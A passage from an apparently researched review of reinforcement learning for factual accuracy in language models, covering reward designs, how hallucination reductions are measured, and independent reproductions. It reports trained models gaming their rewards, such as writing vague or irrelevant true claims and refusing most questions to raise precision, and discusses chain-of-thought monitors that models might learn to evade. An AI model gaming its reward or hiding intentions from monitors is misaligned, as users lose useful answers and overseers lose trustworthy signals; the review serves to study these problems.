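Short questions have a reference answer, but a biography does not. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, scored long answers with VeriScore, a program that uses language models to extract checkable claims and compare them with web search results. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}(\text{judged better than the original model's answer})$$

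The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. VeriScore evaluates only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Like KnowRL, the method checks individual claims but gives the whole response one reward.

Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected precision term if $p$ is above $F/(T+1)$, which is roughly the answer's current precision. This threshold rises as the answers improve. The extra 1 in the denominator also favours longer answers, because one supported claim scores 0.5 while nineteen score 0.95.

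They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned it on its own most accurate responses, and then ran GRPO with different versions of the reward. The figures are averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claim precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
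|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |

The answers in every trained row have more supported claims and about half as many unsupported ones, so the model was not just saying less. But some of the added claims were irrelevant. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. The reward for detail made this worse, so the main version rewards only precision and relevance.

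The abstract reports a reduction in hallucination of 23.1 percentage points, but the supervised stage alone raised precision by 10.9 points. DPO, applied to the same fine-tuned model with pairs chosen by VeriScore, gave nearly the same precision (67.8%) as GRPO, but its answers beat the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. On this evidence, the full reward improved on DPO mainly by keeping answers helpful.

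Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to run VeriScore in training and in testing, but they did not have humans check the results. Other researchers have since re-run the method, calling it FactGRPO.

### Pass or fail for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced claim counts with a binary reward. A verifier model compares the whole response with retrieved web pages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so an answer with one false claim gets the same reward as an answer with fifty.

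They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on this reward, on VeriScore, and on a judge model's rating of general quality from 0 to 10. The last column gives scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a judge model to estimate how much people would like the answers.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
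| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Pass or fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

All three rewards give the whole response a single score, and the algorithm is the same. Rewarding factual accuracy instead of general quality lowered the share of false claims by 25 to 28 percentage points. This result strongly supports the rival explanation. The experiment is nearly the reverse of the clean test proposed earlier, because it keeps the unit being scored fixed and varies the criterion.

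The quality rating is a fair stand-in for the preferences used in standard RLHF, although it comes from a model. Training with this rating increased false claims in long answers for Qwen3-4B too, from 66.2% to 68.1%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, because the judge model gave more weight to detail.

Pass-or-fail marks beat VeriScore, which is surprising because VeriScore gives partial credit and so more information. With VeriScore, the model learned to write vague, trivially true statements. The advantage may not come from the coarser score, though, because the two rewards also penalise different things. VeriScore penalises claims that the search results don't cover, whereas the pass-or-fail verifier penalises only contradictions.

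On its own, the pass-or-fail reward would also train the model never to answer, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns 1, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns only $p$ on average. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened that penalty, the model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

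With a suitable penalty, wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. Right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model was told to guess if unsure, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so its knowledge had changed little. The abstract reports "44.4%" fewer incorrect answers on PopQA, which is a drop in percentage points, but its 39.3% reduction for long answers is relative.

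The results are most encouraging for biographies, where the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell by about three-quarters, even though the model received no separate reward for each claim.

Another way to discourage omissions is to reward coverage directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards answers for covering a checklist of facts that the original model is known to express correctly. It adds a score from a reward model trained to judge truthfulness. Neither reward requires document searches during training.

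Neither the VeriScore study nor the pass-or-fail study trained a version with the same checker and a separate reward for each claim. The RLFH and Mask-DPO experiments did hold the checker fixed, and rewarding smaller parts of a response added about two to nine points of precision over rewarding the response as a whole. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ, but the criterion for the reward seems to matter considerably more than whether it applies to the whole response or to parts of it.

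### Can a total replace marks for each step?

A whole-response score might simply need more data to teach the same lesson. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a theorem about how much more. They assume that every step has a true reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$, where $a_h$ is the step and $s_h$ is the situation in which the model takes it. With process supervision, the learner sees the reward for each of the $H$ steps. With outcome supervision, it sees only their sum:

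$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

A learning algorithm can often recover the step rewards from the total reward for each response. Suppose each true sentence is worth 1 and each false one 0. If a response made of sentences A and B scores 2, while A with C and B with C each score 1, then C must be false, even though nobody labelled it. Jia and colleagues use least squares to choose the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals.

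Their theorem limits the error in the result. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a model $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the value that the estimated step rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in the data, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes a step in a given situation to how often the model that produced the data took it. If $\pi$ often takes steps that are rare in the data, $C$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

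For a fixed error, the data that this bound requires grow with $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many responses. That can be a lot of responses, but the growth is far slower than the exponential growth suggested by earlier analyses, which needed the data to cover whole sequences. For example, a model that is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps is 1,024 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

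Avoiding exponential growth depends on different sequences passing through the same situations. In a language model, the situation is usually all the text so far, so the last step together with its situation is the entire response, and $C$ can be as large as the ratio for whole sequences. This weakens the standard guarantees for both kinds of supervision, so the comparison between them still holds, but both guarantees may be of little use.

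A bigger limitation for hallucination is that the outcome label can miss false claims made before the final answer. The theorem concerns a total that includes every step's true reward, but in the Shelley example the final-answer label is 1 whether the response gives the year as 1851 or 1871. Even if a learner recovered step rewards that add up perfectly to this label, the two dates would score equally. More data can't help, because the label contains no information about the date. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses this narrower definition of outcome supervision. In its example, a compliance assistant takes twelve steps of legal reasoning and gets a label only for its verdict.

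The same limitation applies to preferences. Jia and colleagues extend their result to choices between two responses, but they assume the choices depend on the true total rewards. If the reward is supposed to measure truth, labellers who miss a false date violate that assumption.

They also prove that an advantage function, which scores how much a step changes the expected outcome, can serve as an optimal step reward. Like the hybrid labels described earlier, this score would be almost the same for 1871 as for 1851.

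The theorem is more relevant to a whole-response score based on the number of false claims. Given enough varied responses, a model could learn from such a score what it would learn from separate marks for each claim, and the separate marks would mainly speed up learning. Wu and colleagues' experiment with toxic text, in which the sentence rewards added up to the whole-text reward, is consistent with this.

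### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Some developers may not want to reward reasoning steps even if doing so works. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that automated graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, in some RL training. This implies that OpenAI normally keeps the CoT out of grading. A developer with such a rule can't use FSPO, FaithRL or KnowRL on that reasoning, but can still reward individual sentences in the answer that the user sees.

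The reason for the rule is safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using automated monitors to read the chain of thought and flag harmful intentions that a model has learned not to reveal in its answers. If training also penalised the reasoning, the model might learn to leave those intentions out of it too. Penalising only false statements of fact may carry less of this risk, but the grader would still have to read the reasoning. Without such a penalty, final-answer RL can keep reinforcing the false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal found in the reasoning behind right answers.

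## What a percentage reduction in hallucination measures

A percentage reduction can be absolute, like the 28.9 points for TruthRL, or relative. If an error rate falls from $e_0$ to $e_1$, the two figures are

$$\text{absolute reduction} = e_0 - e_1, \qquad \text{relative reduction} = \frac{e_0 - e_1}{e_0}$$

A fall in the error rate from 60% to 30% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the first removes 30 errors per hundred answers and the second removes one. The relative reduction also depends heavily on which baseline's error rate is used as $e_0$.

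### Four percentages from one table

Uesato and colleagues published enough results on trace error to support very different headlines. All four of these comparisons come from the same table in their paper:

| From | To | Trace error | Absolute change (points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, examples in the prompt | Worked solutions, then RL against the ORM | 14.0% → 3.4% | −10.6 | −76% |
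| Few-shot start, final-answer RL | Worked solutions, then RL against the PRM | 12.4% → 3.8% | −8.6 | −69% |
| Worked solutions, then final-answer RL | Worked solutions, then RL against the PRM | 3.7% → 3.8% | +0.1 | +3% |
| Worked solutions, then RL against the ORM | Worked solutions, then RL against the PRM | 3.4% → 3.8% | +0.4 | +12% |

The first comparison comes from the abstract. Its baseline is another group's result with PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that was not fine-tuned for the task. The 76% reduction therefore combines the effects of a different model, fine-tuning, RL and selection by a reward model. The system that reached 3.4% also learned from an outcome reward model, whose labels came from final answers, so the 76% does not isolate the effect of rewarding steps.

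In the second comparison, only one side had learned from worked solutions, and the reduction disappears once both have.

The 12% rise in the last row is no more informative, because the two raters' ranges, 0.0–6.8% and 0.5–7.1%, overlap almost entirely. At the lower ends, the rate goes from zero to 0.5% of solutions, and a relative change can't be calculated from a baseline of zero. At the upper ends, the relative rise is 4%.

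Both percentages are also subject to chance. If we treat each set of 200 solutions as a random sample, a rough 95% interval for the 12% rise runs from a 60% fall to a tripling. The interval for the 69% fall runs from a 33% fall to an 86% fall, so that difference is probably not due to chance.

### What trace error leaves out

Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct final answers, so it is not the overall rate at which a model writes wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues chose it because they were most interested in errors that checking the final answer would miss. A teacher can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but has more trouble finding a wrong step in a solution whose answer is right.

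The percentage reduction is smaller when solutions with wrong final answers are included. The few-shot system got 16.6% of final answers wrong, and its trace error among solutions with correct answers was 12.4%. If every wrong answer involves a mistake somewhere, about 26.9% of its solutions contained a mistake, compared with about 16.2% for the PRM-trained system. That is a relative reduction of 40% rather than 69%.

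Trace error can rise when a model improves. For example, a model that solves 80 problems out of 100, with a wrong step in eight of the solutions, has a trace error of 10%. If after training it also solves ten harder problems, five of them with a wrong step, its trace error rises to 13 out of 90, or 14.4%, a relative increase of 44%. Yet none of the original solutions got worse, and the model has five more solutions with no wrong steps.

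### Per question, per attempt and per claim

Abstention creates a similar problem with the denominator. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, while another answers 60 of them, declines the rest, and gets 24 wrong. The second model makes 40% fewer errors per question asked, but both models get 40% of their attempted answers wrong. The second model also gives fewer right answers, 36 instead of 60.

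The released KnowRL model is an extreme real case. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions, with these results:

| Measure | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 | −93% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 98.0% | 94.3% | −4% |
| Right answers | 9 | 2 | −78% |
| Right answers per attempt | 2.0% | 5.7% | +185% |

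The model declined 10% of the questions before training and 93% after. Ren and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the questions the model answers, so accuracy nearly triples here even though the model gets seven fewer questions right.

A system can also abstain selectively, declining the problems it is more likely to get wrong, and then errors per attempt fall too. When Uesato and colleagues had their system decline 30% of problems, errors per attempt fell by 81% and errors per problem fell by 87%, but right answers also fell, from 85.9% of all problems to about 68.1%.

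For long answers, the unit is usually a claim, and the same change in behaviour can be a 50% reduction, a 10% reduction or no reduction, depending on the measure. If a model shortens a response from 20 claims, four of them false, to ten claims, two of them false, the number of false claims falls by 50%. The number of true claims also halves, from 16 to eight, so precision (the share of claims that are true) stays at 80%. A third measure is the share of responses with at least one false claim. If each claim has an independent one-in-five chance of being false, this share falls from 98.8% to 89.3%, a relative reduction of about 10%.

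### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore count claims

Measuring hallucination starts with identifying the claims in an answer and deciding which are false. Three widely used metrics, FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, automate this by splitting the answer into short claims, finding evidence and checking each claim against it.

*FActScore* (2023) measures claim precision against a chosen knowledge source and averages it over the prompts to which the model responds:

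$$\text{FActScore} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\text{supported facts in the answer to } x}{\text{all facts in the answer to } x} \;\middle|\; \text{the model responds}\right]$$

The score doesn't measure recall, so a model can raise it by abstaining more often or stating fewer facts, as the paper warns. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

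When every fact counts equally, a model can lower its measured hallucination rate by adding easy true facts. The answer about Mary Shelley contains three facts, one of which, her year of death, is false. Adding "Mary Shelley was a writer" lowers the false share from a third to a quarter, a relative reduction of 25%, without correcting the year.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a language model to split the answer into individual facts. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it as running web searches for each fact before judging it. SAFE can therefore be used on topics that lack a good Wikipedia article. It also rewrites vague references, so that "she" becomes "Mary Shelley", and discards facts that it judges irrelevant to the question, so a false claim discarded this way doesn't count against the answer. According to Amatya and colleagues, critics of SAFE argue that this filter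 removes many checkable claims.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that both earlier metrics assume every claim can be checked. "*Frankenstein* is a haunting book," for example, is an opinion that a search for evidence can't settle. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Human evaluators in Song and colleagues' study judged the claims VeriScore extracted to be more sensible than those from competing methods across eight kinds of task.

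VeriScore makes other mistakes. Amatya and colleagues found that it counted bare song titles as supported claims, and that it gave one answer credit twice for the same claim, worded as "was a community leader" and "was an community leader". It also counts a true claim as unsupported if its web search finds no evidence. The claims it extracts also vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half yielded identical lists of claims.

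VeriScore also has a measure of recall, to stop short answers from winning automatically. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives it as

$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims, $P$ is precision and $K$ is the number of correct claims one expects for that kind of question. Take the response that the model shortened from 20 claims to ten. With $K = 20$, its $F_1$ falls from 0.80 to 0.53. With $K = 8$, it stays at 0.89, because eight true claims already earn full recall. So the choice of $K$ decides whether shortening has a cost. Studies often set $K$ to the median number of claims among the models they compare, in which case adding a model to the comparison can change the scores of all the others.

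Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoided $K$ because they did not think it gave a true upper bound on the number of claims to expect. They reported precision and the number of supported claims separately, so readers can at least see a trade-off between them.

### How often people agree with the judge

In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two co-authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their shared label on 84% of those, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Those were probably the easier claims, since VeriScore agreed with the individual annotators only 80% and 75% of the time.

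*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) collected human labels for 958 claims on selected topics and found lower agreement. VeriScore matched the human judgements of factuality 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27. The annotators agreed with one another on 72% of claims, with a kappa of 0.30, so a better metric could not have scored much higher against these labels.

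In both studies, annotators read web search results, which in the second study were VeriScore's own. The studies therefore mainly test whether VeriScore's verdicts match those a person would reach from the evidence. If the search returned nothing useful, or a page about someone else with the same name, the annotators had the same poor evidence.

VeriScore also probably overstates hallucination, because in the first study it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This can distort a comparison between two models even when VeriScore is used to score both. Suppose it rejects 500 of a model's 1,000 claims. At the rates above, about 175 of the rejected claims are supported. If training led the model to leave out exactly those 175, the rejected share would fall from 50% to 39%, a relative reduction of 21%, even though the model still made every unsupported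 claim.

A judge's prompt can matter as much as its model. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had GPT-4o choose the more factual of two long answers. It agreed with the reference labels 63% of the time with one prompt and 78% with another. The researchers' own judge, which could use search, agreed with the reference labels more often than human annotators did. The researchers suggest that people run short of time and get tired, and cite earlier evidence that an assertive tone can distort how many factual errors people notice. Human agreement is therefore an imperfect standard for long answers, especially if the annotators have no time to look things up.

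Judges of mathematical reasoning also disagree about where an error is. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used the average of GPT-5's and o3's markings as the reference answer. On MATH-500 solutions with errors, o4-mini's markings had an F1 score of 71 out of 100 against this reference, and GPT-4.1's had 47. On solutions with no errors according to the reference, both models left more than 98% of the text unmarked. The judges mostly agreed that sound solutions were sound, but not about which words were wrong in the others, and a step reward depends on locating the errors. Human raters gave the reference markings 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics, so the markings seem reasonable, but this rating doesn't give their error rate.

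### When the checker that gave the reward also marks the test

A checker's errors matter more when the model was trained against that checker. For example, if a model makes 100 claims and 40 are false, a checker that passes every true claim but misses one false claim in ten will flag 36. If training then replaces those 36 with 18 true claims and 18 false ones that the checker misses, the checker will flag none, a measured reduction of 100%. The actual number of false claims will have fallen from 40 to 22, a reduction of 45%.

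A second checker with different weaknesses would find most of the remaining 22. So it helped that Gu and colleagues scored Mask-DPO with FActScore as well as with ANAH-v2, the model that labelled its training data.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and the final test and changed only the language model inside it, which is a weaker safeguard. GPT-4o, used in the final test, may well catch claims that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted in training, but both versions of VeriScore follow the same rules about what counts.

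For instance, neither version deducts precision for a supported claim that is irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this kind of reward, but without its relevance term, and asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The output was a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This scored 0.93 for factual precision. A better grading model would not have lowered the score, because the statements about garden designers are true.

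### What RLFR's 58% includes

Several of these problems affect a result from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) introduced RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards) and reported 58% less hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

The rewards come from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). One probe finds factual claims in a response and another estimates whether each is false. If the second probe scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, a separate prompt has the model keep, correct or retract it. Two more probes estimate whether the correction or retraction worked, and their scores are the RL reward.

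This reward is fine-grained because it applies to one short passage about one claim. But the training never directly rewards the model for writing a correct claim in the first place.

The first two probes can also run after training, in what Prasad and colleagues call a harness. When the probes flag a claim, the harness inserts the model's correction or retraction into the response, and the model continues from there. The 58% figure is for the trained model running in this harness, which also generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose one.

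These averages follow from the paper's published counts. A false claim doesn't count as an error if the model then corrected or retracted it, but a true claim that the model wrongly changed does.

| Gemma-3-12B-IT | False claims left per response | Reduction from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no harness | 17.5 | – |
| Trained, no harness | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained, with harness | 12.0 | 31% |
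| Trained, with harness | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained, with harness, best of 32 corrections | 7.4 | 58% |

Without the harness, training reduces the hallucination count by only 10%. The harness without RL reduces it by about three times as much. If both models run in the harness with one correction per claim, training lowers the count from 12.0 to 7.6, or 37%. The 37% figure is relevant to developers who plan to use the harness, and the 10% figure to those who only want better weights.

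The harness helps partly by changing what the model writes next. Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 of the 58 points to this effect, and only 13 to the corrections and retractions themselves. A model that has just retracted a claim seems to become more careful, and it avoids building later claims on the mistake. Goodfire's post announcing the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting the untrained model's own corrections is enough to produce a 24.9% reduction in this way.

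Without the harness, the trained model made 63.4 claims per response and the untrained one 63.6, so the 10% reduction does not come from making fewer claims. The share of claims that were false fell from about 27.6% to 24.9%. In a blind comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's responses 50.9% of the time, so their overall quality seems to have stayed the same.

The percentage only partly reflects the harness's drawbacks. Before training, the model kept roughly a third of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept practically none, so it damaged nearly one true claim per response. In about 3% of responses, a bad correction disrupted the rest of the answer. One such response alternated between discussing a Supreme Court case and disclaiming any knowledge of it.

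For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the examples used to train the reward probes. This reduced hallucinations by 39.4% with the harness and not at all without it. RL therefore had a benefit that supervised fine-tuning did not, although the researchers evaluated the fine-tuned model with only one random seed. They did not compare RLFR with standard RLHF or final-answer RL.

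Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the claims used to train the probes and also graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are therefore "internally consistent by construction", and they audited some by hand. The rewards came from the probes rather than directly from Gemini, but the probes learned to imitate Gemini, so the same mistakes could affect both training and grading.

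### What a percentage has to state

A percentage reduction needs seven pieces of information before a reader can compare it with another. For RLFR's 58%, they are these:

| Information | RLFR's 58% |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Untrained Gemma-3-12B-IT, without the harness |
| Unit | False claims left after corrections and retractions |
| Denominator | Responses to a test set of 999 prompts, not claims |
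| Abstention | The model successfully retracted about 36% of the false claims that the probes caught, and corrected 22% |
| Length | 59.1 claims per response, down from 63.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which also labelled the probes' training data |
| Uncertainty | 57% to 59% across three random seeds, not counting the judge's errors |

To show that process supervision beats outcome supervision, a study must also use a baseline that started from the same weights and was trained with the outcome reward. If the process-supervised model uses a harness or picks the best of many samples, the baseline must do the same.

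## Whether reported gains survive independent reproduction

The researchers who designed each method measured most of the gains described so far, using models, tests and judges they chose. Other groups have since re-run several of the methods. Gains tended to shrink or vanish when the task, training data or scoring of refusals changed.

The most thorough reproduction attempt is an October 2026 preprint by Amatya and colleagues, which covers FLAME, KnowRL, FactGRPO (which uses the VeriScore reward) and two other methods. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels both whole responses and single sentences. *FAITH* (2026) has a model answer a question several times, uses the agreement among the answers to estimate whether the model has learned the fact, and adds this estimate to the prompt before training with PPO.

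| Method | What the checker looks at | What receives the reward or label |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Claims in a long answer | Whole response |
| FactAlign | Claims in a long answer | Whole response and each sentence |
| KnowRL | Final answer and facts in the reasoning | Whole response |
| FactGRPO | Claims in a long answer | Whole response |
| FAITH | A short answer, given the estimate | Whole response |

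Only FactAlign gives each sentence its own training signal, so the study mainly tests whole-response rewards for factuality and provides little evidence on whether rewarding smaller units works better.

### Results in the original set-ups

Amatya and colleagues first followed each paper's own model, data and metric as closely as the released material allowed. No method reproduced in full. These are the gains in percentage points:

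| Method and measure | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision, compared with ordinary DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign: F1@100, released Llama 3 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign: F1@100, Gemma 2B retrained | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: right answers per attempt, released model | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH: precision on "known" questions, PPO stage only | +1.2 | +0.3 |

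In the re-run, FLAME's biography precision was 54.2%, hardly above the 53.9% of a model with ordinary supervised training and no preference stage. FLAME beat ordinary DPO mainly because ordinary DPO had lowered precision to 51.6%. That 2.3-point drop is almost the same as the 2.4 points Lin and colleagues found, so the harm from scoring whole responses for helpfulness reproduced better than FLAME's remedy for it. Lin and colleagues also claimed that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. They reported that a judge preferred its answers to ordinary DPO's 51.2% of the time, but Amatya and colleagues got 37.7%. Amatya and colleagues had to use a newer judge and substitute other reward models for the unreleased ones, which may explain part of the difference.

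The FactGRPO figure is the least informative. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained all of the model's weights on 40 high-end processors. Amatya and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training. In their run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, too little to show how training on that reward would affect the model. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a tenth of the budget rather than the method.

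They wrote to all five groups about discrepancies between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time of writing. It supplied missing training data for the last stage, which corrects answers with retrieved documents, and confirmed that the Llama 3 configuration for that stage was lost. The published gain averages about 10 points for the full system but only 1.2 without retrieval, so most of that gain remains untested.

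### FactAlign depends on its data mixture

FactAlign uses KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each text instead of a pair of texts to compare. A whole response counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, where F1@100 is the F1 score with 100 supported claims as full recall. A sentence counts as good only if every claim in it is supported.

Huang and Chen raised Gemma 2B's F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5, but its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6% while the number of claims per response doubled, from 67 to 135. Length alone could account for the gain. At the old precision, 135 claims would include about 105 supported ones, which gives full recall and an F1 of

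$$\frac{2 \times 0.774 \times 1}{0.774 + 1} \approx 0.87$$

Although the score improved, the number of unsupported claims rose from roughly 15 to 28 per response, which would have been worse for a reader who wanted fewer false statements.

The sentence labels seem to have helped. When Huang and Chen trained for a single round, removing them lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. But this comparison changes what is rewarded as well as the unit being labeled, because the whole-response labels reward both length and accuracy, while the sentence labels reward only accuracy.

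The published recipe also mixes in general preference data, which Amatya and colleagues left out when they retrained Gemma. Their model ended 2.6 points below its baseline. Huang and Chen had also tested the method without the general data. F1@100 was 61.3, slightly below the baseline, and precision dropped to 65.7%. They found that the model overfitted and often repeated itself. General preference data on its own raised F1@100 to 68.9 but cut precision to 69.9%. The gain in precision therefore needed both kinds of data, and the sentence-level loss is unlikely to reproduce it without the mixture.

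The released Llama 3 model, which was trained with the full recipe, did better. On 190 prompts, it averaged 12.0 unsupported claims per response, compared with 14.7 for its starting model, and made slightly more supported claims. This is the most convincing improvement in the study, and it came from the only method that used sentence labels. However, the study had no matching model trained without those labels, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from them.

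### KnowRL and the price of a refusal

KnowRL's released model declined to answer 93% of SimpleQA questions, which raised its score because refusals are excluded. Ren and colleagues reported a refusal rate of only about 41% on their own SimpleQA sample, so they may have tested a different model from the one they released.

When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, four of five runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions. The other run used both a supervised warm-up stage and the learning rate given in the paper, which is a tenth of the one in the released code. Neither was enough alone. They also found a formatting error that halved the number of facts the checker could extract from the reasoning, but fixing it did not prevent the refusals.

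The reward itself explains most of this. Guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least two-thirds, and on questions this hard it is nearly always lower. Under the published rules, a refusal earns at least 0 in total even when the format is wrong, whereas the stable run's average reward was −0.64. That run apparently avoided collapse because the model never learned to refuse, which would have earned the highest average reward.

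Fan and colleagues re-ran KnowRL to compare it with CorVer and also found that refusals increased during training. After 200 steps, Qwen3-4B explicitly refused about 66% of their 40,964 test questions. They count a refusal as a wrong answer, so average accuracy fell from 28.6% before training to 20.8% after 100 steps and 19.1% after 200. Refusing therefore raises the score under one convention and lowers it under the other, and neither convention measures how many false answers a user would see.

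A gain from abstention does show up when wrong answers are counted separately, and it can then carry over to an independent reproduction. Ren and colleagues ran TruthRL, another group's whole-response reward that gives 0 for "I don't know", on two models as a competitor to their own method. The table gives the percentage of the 300 questions in each test that the models answered wrongly.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: SimpleQA / ChineseSimpleQA | Skywork-OR1-7B: SimpleQA / ChineseSimpleQA |
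|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 / 68.3 | 76.3 / 67.0 |
| TruthRL | 61.0 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 62.0 |
| KnowRL | 57.7 / 58.3 | 60.3 / 52.3 |

TruthRL reduced wrong answers in all four cases, mostly by refusing more. KnowRL, which also checks the facts in the reasoning, did better than TruthRL in three cases and worse in one. With 300 questions per test, only its ten-point lead on Skywork's Chinese questions looks too large to be chance.

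### Five methods on one base model

For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues used small adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods. They graded short answers with GPT-4o and long ones with VeriScore. The short-answer columns show percentages of questions, and the claim figures are averages per biography.

| Training | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: right / wrong / declined | Biographies: supported / unsupported claims | Biography precision |
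|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 / 47.6 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 15.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4 / 46.8 / 10.8 | 10.6 / 12.9 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5 / 45.4 / 11.1 | 11.7 / 15.4 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3 / 47.3 / 12.4 | 11.3 / 18.5 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1 / 40.1 / 36.8 | 10.1 / 15.3 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 80.1 / 2.9 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 37.4% |

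No method significantly beat the untrained model overall. On long answers, the only two significant gains were on biographies, after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision was 37.2%, against 28.3% for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged less than one claim each. FactGRPO's F1 was 0.342, against 0.325 for the untrained model, but this gain was significant only when full recall was set at 20 claims, and not at 23.

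The change of task hurt FAITH because its supervised stage trains on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to three. In the original set-up, the model answered "known" questions correctly more than twice as often as "unknown" ones, so FAITH's estimates of what the model knows were informative. Yet the model almost never declined to answer, even though 17% to 56% of questions were labelled "unknown".

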